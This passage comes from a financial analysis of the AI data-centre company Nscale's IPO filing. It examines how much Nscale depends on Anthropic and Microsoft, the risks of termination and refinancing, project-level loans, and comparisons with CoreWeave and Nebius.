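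| When Anthropic leaves | Nscale has spent | Nscale owes lenders | Rent still due from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before construction | $1 billion | nothing | none |
| After the chips arrive, before Anthropic accepts them | $30 billion | $24 billion | none, if Nscale was late |
| Three years into service | $30 billion | about $13 billion | about $22 billion, unless Nscale broke the contract |

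Before construction, Nscale could write off part of the $1 billion and offer the land and power project to someone else. Once it has bought the chips, it owes the lenders about $5.2 billion a year whether or not it has a tenant. A replacement customer paying 30% less than Anthropic would cover that sum but leave nothing for fuel, staff or repairs. Selling the servers might not clear the debt. If they had cost $23 billion and sold for 60% of that, Nscale would still owe about $10 billion and would be left with a building without computers.

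The worst time for Nscale to lose Anthropic would be just before Anthropic accepts the chips, when Nscale's debt would be largest and the take-or-pay terms would not yet apply. Three years into service, Nscale would have repaid almost half of the loan. If Anthropic then left without a valid reason, Nscale could claim the remaining rent, though that claim would be worth much less if Anthropic had run out of money.

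Nscale has replaced departing customers before. 金融界 reports that OpenAI withdrew in April 2026 from its Stargate data-centre projects with Nscale in Norway and Britain. Microsoft took over the Norwegian data centre, and Google planned to replace OpenAI in the British project. Anthropic later took the first building at Monarch after Microsoft dropped out.

These replacements show that large AI companies were competing for capacity in 2026, which would help Nscale if Anthropic left while capacity was still scarce. But Microsoft and Google had both passed on the Monarch deal that Anthropic took, according to The Next Web, so Nscale might have to find a less obvious tenant. Microsoft and Google might be more interested in a finished building with working power than they were in a plan, but they would also know that Nscale had debts to pay and no tenant, and could ask for a lower price.

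### The filing's warnings about large customers

In its risk factors, Nscale warns that a limited number of customers account for a large part of its revenue. CoreWeave used almost the same words in its prospectus, so the warning is not specific to Nscale. Journalists have reported a date, an amount or a contract term for only some of the risks from large customers. For the others, the filing may contain only a general warning, or journalists may have left out the details.

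The accounts include no renewal terms, but their contract dates help in judging the risk of non-renewal. Microsoft's commitments run through December 2033. Anthropic's six-year terms start as it accepts each block of capacity, so the first would end in late 2033 if Monarch opens on time. Nscale might therefore have to renew or replace much of its business over a period of about a year, when many of its chips would be six years old. Some of Microsoft's orders probably end earlier, which would spread the risk a little.

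The accounts explain how termination could happen more clearly than they explain any other risk. Besides Anthropic's right to leave if the project lacks funding or runs late, the contract sets strict standards for a continuous supply of computing, according to 李 in *AI数据中心“新贵”Nscale IPO*, an article based on Bloomberg's reporting. So Nscale could lose the contract even after Monarch opens if the service proves unreliable.

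The accounts do not give the level of reliability Anthropic requires. A typical standard in cloud computing is 99.9% availability, which allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. If Anthropic's standard is similar, Nscale would have little room for faults in a new power plant that it must run without relying on the public grid.

The accounts don't describe how late payment would affect Nscale or give a figure for it, but the likely effect can be estimated. Anthropic's rent would average about $620 million a month, and the loan in the example would require payments of about $430 million a month. If Anthropic paid one month late, Nscale would have to find the $430 million elsewhere or ask its lenders to wait. A company with hundreds of customers can usually cover one late payment with money from the others.

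Anthropic's other contracts suggest that it has a lot of bargaining power, though the accounts also don't give a specific measure of the customers' bargaining power. 龙 put the computing capacity that Anthropic had secured over 11 months at $517 billion in early September 2026. If that includes the Nscale deal, Nscale supplies about 9% of the total, while Anthropic provides 43% of Nscale's contract value. Anthropic could probably manage without Monarch more easily than Nscale could manage without Anthropic. But Anthropic needs capacity soon, and a new supplier might take two years to deliver, which gives Nscale some leverage.

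Microsoft has leverage over Nscale partly because Nscale wants it to take more capacity and extend its existing contracts. This gives Nscale a reason to be flexible about prices or delays, even where a contract favours it. That may be one reason Microsoft appears to pay less per GPU than Anthropic.

Large customers could also build more of their own capacity. The accounts give no figure for this risk and no contract term that would limit it. Microsoft is the clearer case because it already builds data centres around the world and designs its own Maia AI chips. It rents from neoclouds when it cannot build fast enough. If its own construction caught up with demand, it would still have to pay for the capacity it had accepted from Nscale, but it would have less reason to renew. The first effect on Nscale would probably be the loss of new orders, such as the Texas expansion that Microsoft declined.

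Anthropic's credit is harder to judge than Microsoft's. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, and the accounts mention no guarantee of its rent from a stronger company. Its commitment to Nscale is also one of many. If its sales grew more slowly than it expects, it would have to find the money for $517 billion of computing while its suppliers were trying to repay their own loans. Nscale would then compete with much larger suppliers to get paid or to limit its share of any cuts.

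Nscale's two largest customers are also linked to each other. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft could therefore use some of the capacity it rents from Nscale to serve Anthropic. If Anthropic got into financial trouble, Microsoft would still owe Nscale rent, but it would have more spare capacity and less need to order from Nscale again.

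### Loans tied to the contracts

Nscale's lenders also depend on these customers. Nscale says the borrower for the $1.85 billion Texas loan is a separate company, Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV. An SPV, or special-purpose vehicle, holds the assets and debts of a single project. This gives the lenders a claim on the project's chips and, normally, its rent, and makes it harder for Nscale's other creditors to take them.

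Loans of this kind usually let lenders refuse further instalments, keep the project's spare cash or demand early repayment if the main customer leaves. Press accounts of the filing do not report which of these terms apply to Nscale. If its lenders have such rights, losing a customer would cut off both rent and new borrowing at the site. The SPV could protect Nscale's other sites from some of the damage, as long as the parent company had not guaranteed the loan.

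金融界 reports that, according to the filing, management considered whether there was "substantial doubt" about Nscale's ability to continue as a going concern, meaning its ability to pay its debts as they fall due over the next year. The doubt arose because Nscale's forecasts relied on loans and share sales that no lender or investor had yet committed to. Management concluded that it could remove the doubt by delaying or reducing spending on construction and equipment.

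That conclusion is reasonable, because Nscale does not have to buy $30 billion of chips and buildings until it has the money. But if it saved cash by slowing work on a customer's site, it might owe penalties or give the customer a right to leave. Delaying sites that have no tenant would cost it little. Delaying Monarch would save the most money but also put the most contract value at risk.

### CoreWeave's experience

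CoreWeave listed in March 2025 with a similar dependence on Microsoft. It disclosed in its prospectus that Microsoft supplied 62% of its 2024 revenue, up from 35% in 2023, and that its two largest customers together supplied 77%. Microsoft's share rose again in 2025, to about 67%, according to 李.

| Company and period | Revenue | Largest customer's share |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, 2024 | $1.9 billion | Microsoft, 62% |
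| CoreWeave, 2025 | about $5.1 billion | Microsoft, about 67% |
| Nscale, 2025 | $33.0 million | Microsoft, about 73% |
| Nscale, first half of 2026 | $140.6 million | unnamed, 52% |

CoreWeave signed a contract worth up to $11.9 billion with OpenAI shortly before listing, expanded it twice during 2025 and added a $14.2 billion contract with Meta. Its revenue from customers other than Microsoft more than doubled, from about $0.7 billion to $1.7 billion. Microsoft's share of revenue still rose because capacity it had ordered earlier was coming into service during the same period. Nscale will probably see a similar lag, because Anthropic's contract makes its order book look more balanced about two years before it can make its revenue more balanced.

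CoreWeave's experience is also somewhat encouraging for Nscale. Semafor reported in March 2025 that Microsoft had declined an option to buy about $12 billion more capacity from CoreWeave, and that OpenAI had taken it instead. CoreWeave then grew quickly, and Microsoft remained its largest customer. So Microsoft's refusal to expand in Texas does not mean that its existing business with Nscale is about to end.

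However, CoreWeave was a much larger business when it listed. It had more than 250,000 GPUs running at the end of 2024, ten times as many as Nscale had in August 2026, and had already delivered large sites for Microsoft. Both companies rely heavily on a few customers, but CoreWeave's revenue was already coming in, while Nscale's contracts mostly depend on future construction.

CoreWeave also told investors that customers typically prepaid 15% to 25% of a contract's value. That makes it more likely that the $19.2 billion of customer cash that Cape Fear Advisors mentioned is prepayments. If so, losing a customer could cost Nscale more, since it might have to return money it had already spent on chips.

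Nebius is less dependent on one buyer. 李 reports that Bloomberg estimated in March 2026 that Microsoft and Meta together supplied about half of its annual revenue. Neoclouds commonly rely on a few customers, but to varying degrees. Redburn, a research firm owned by the bank Rothschild & Co, gave Nscale's listed competitors a "sell" rating in September, saying that their growth depended closely on obtaining funding. That warning applies more strongly to Nscale because so little of its capacity is in service.

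### When concentration makes borrowing cheaper

A neocloud with a few large customers can be safer to lend to than one with many small ones. A lender can assess one long contract with a strong company much more easily than hundreds of short contracts with start-ups, some of which will fail or move to a cheaper provider. Nscale can also design a whole site for one tenant and avoid the cost of finding new users every few months.

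This argument fits Microsoft well. Both S&P and Moody's give Microsoft their highest credit rating, so lenders have little reason to worry that it will be unable to pay. If having Microsoft as the main customer in Texas cut the interest rate on the $1.85 billion loan there from 10% to 6%, Nscale would save $74 million a year once it had borrowed the full amount. Those savings would equal more than half of Nscale's revenue in the first half of 2026.

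Microsoft's credit does not protect lenders against late delivery or faulty equipment, so its benefit is greatest at sites that are already working and smaller at those that Nscale still has to finish building. A second customer with a weaker credit record would not remove that construction risk.

The argument only partly fits Anthropic. A six-year contract for an entire building gives lenders predictable rent, and Anthropic's fast-growing business gives it a strong reason to use the capacity. But lenders have to judge whether a young company can keep paying until about 2033 while meeting much larger commitments elsewhere. The talks about an Nvidia guarantee for Monarch suggest that Anthropic's contract alone was not enough to secure the terms Nscale wanted, although lenders may have been at least as worried about construction.

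If that uncertainty led lenders to charge 11% instead of 8% on the $24 billion in the example, Nscale's yearly payments would rise by almost $500 million, to about $5.7 billion. The increase would take more than a fifth of what Anthropic's rent leaves after debt payments. A successful Anthropic IPO would give lenders regular accounts to study and Anthropic more cash to pay its bills, so Nscale's borrowing costs at Monarch may depend on Anthropic's listing as well as its own.
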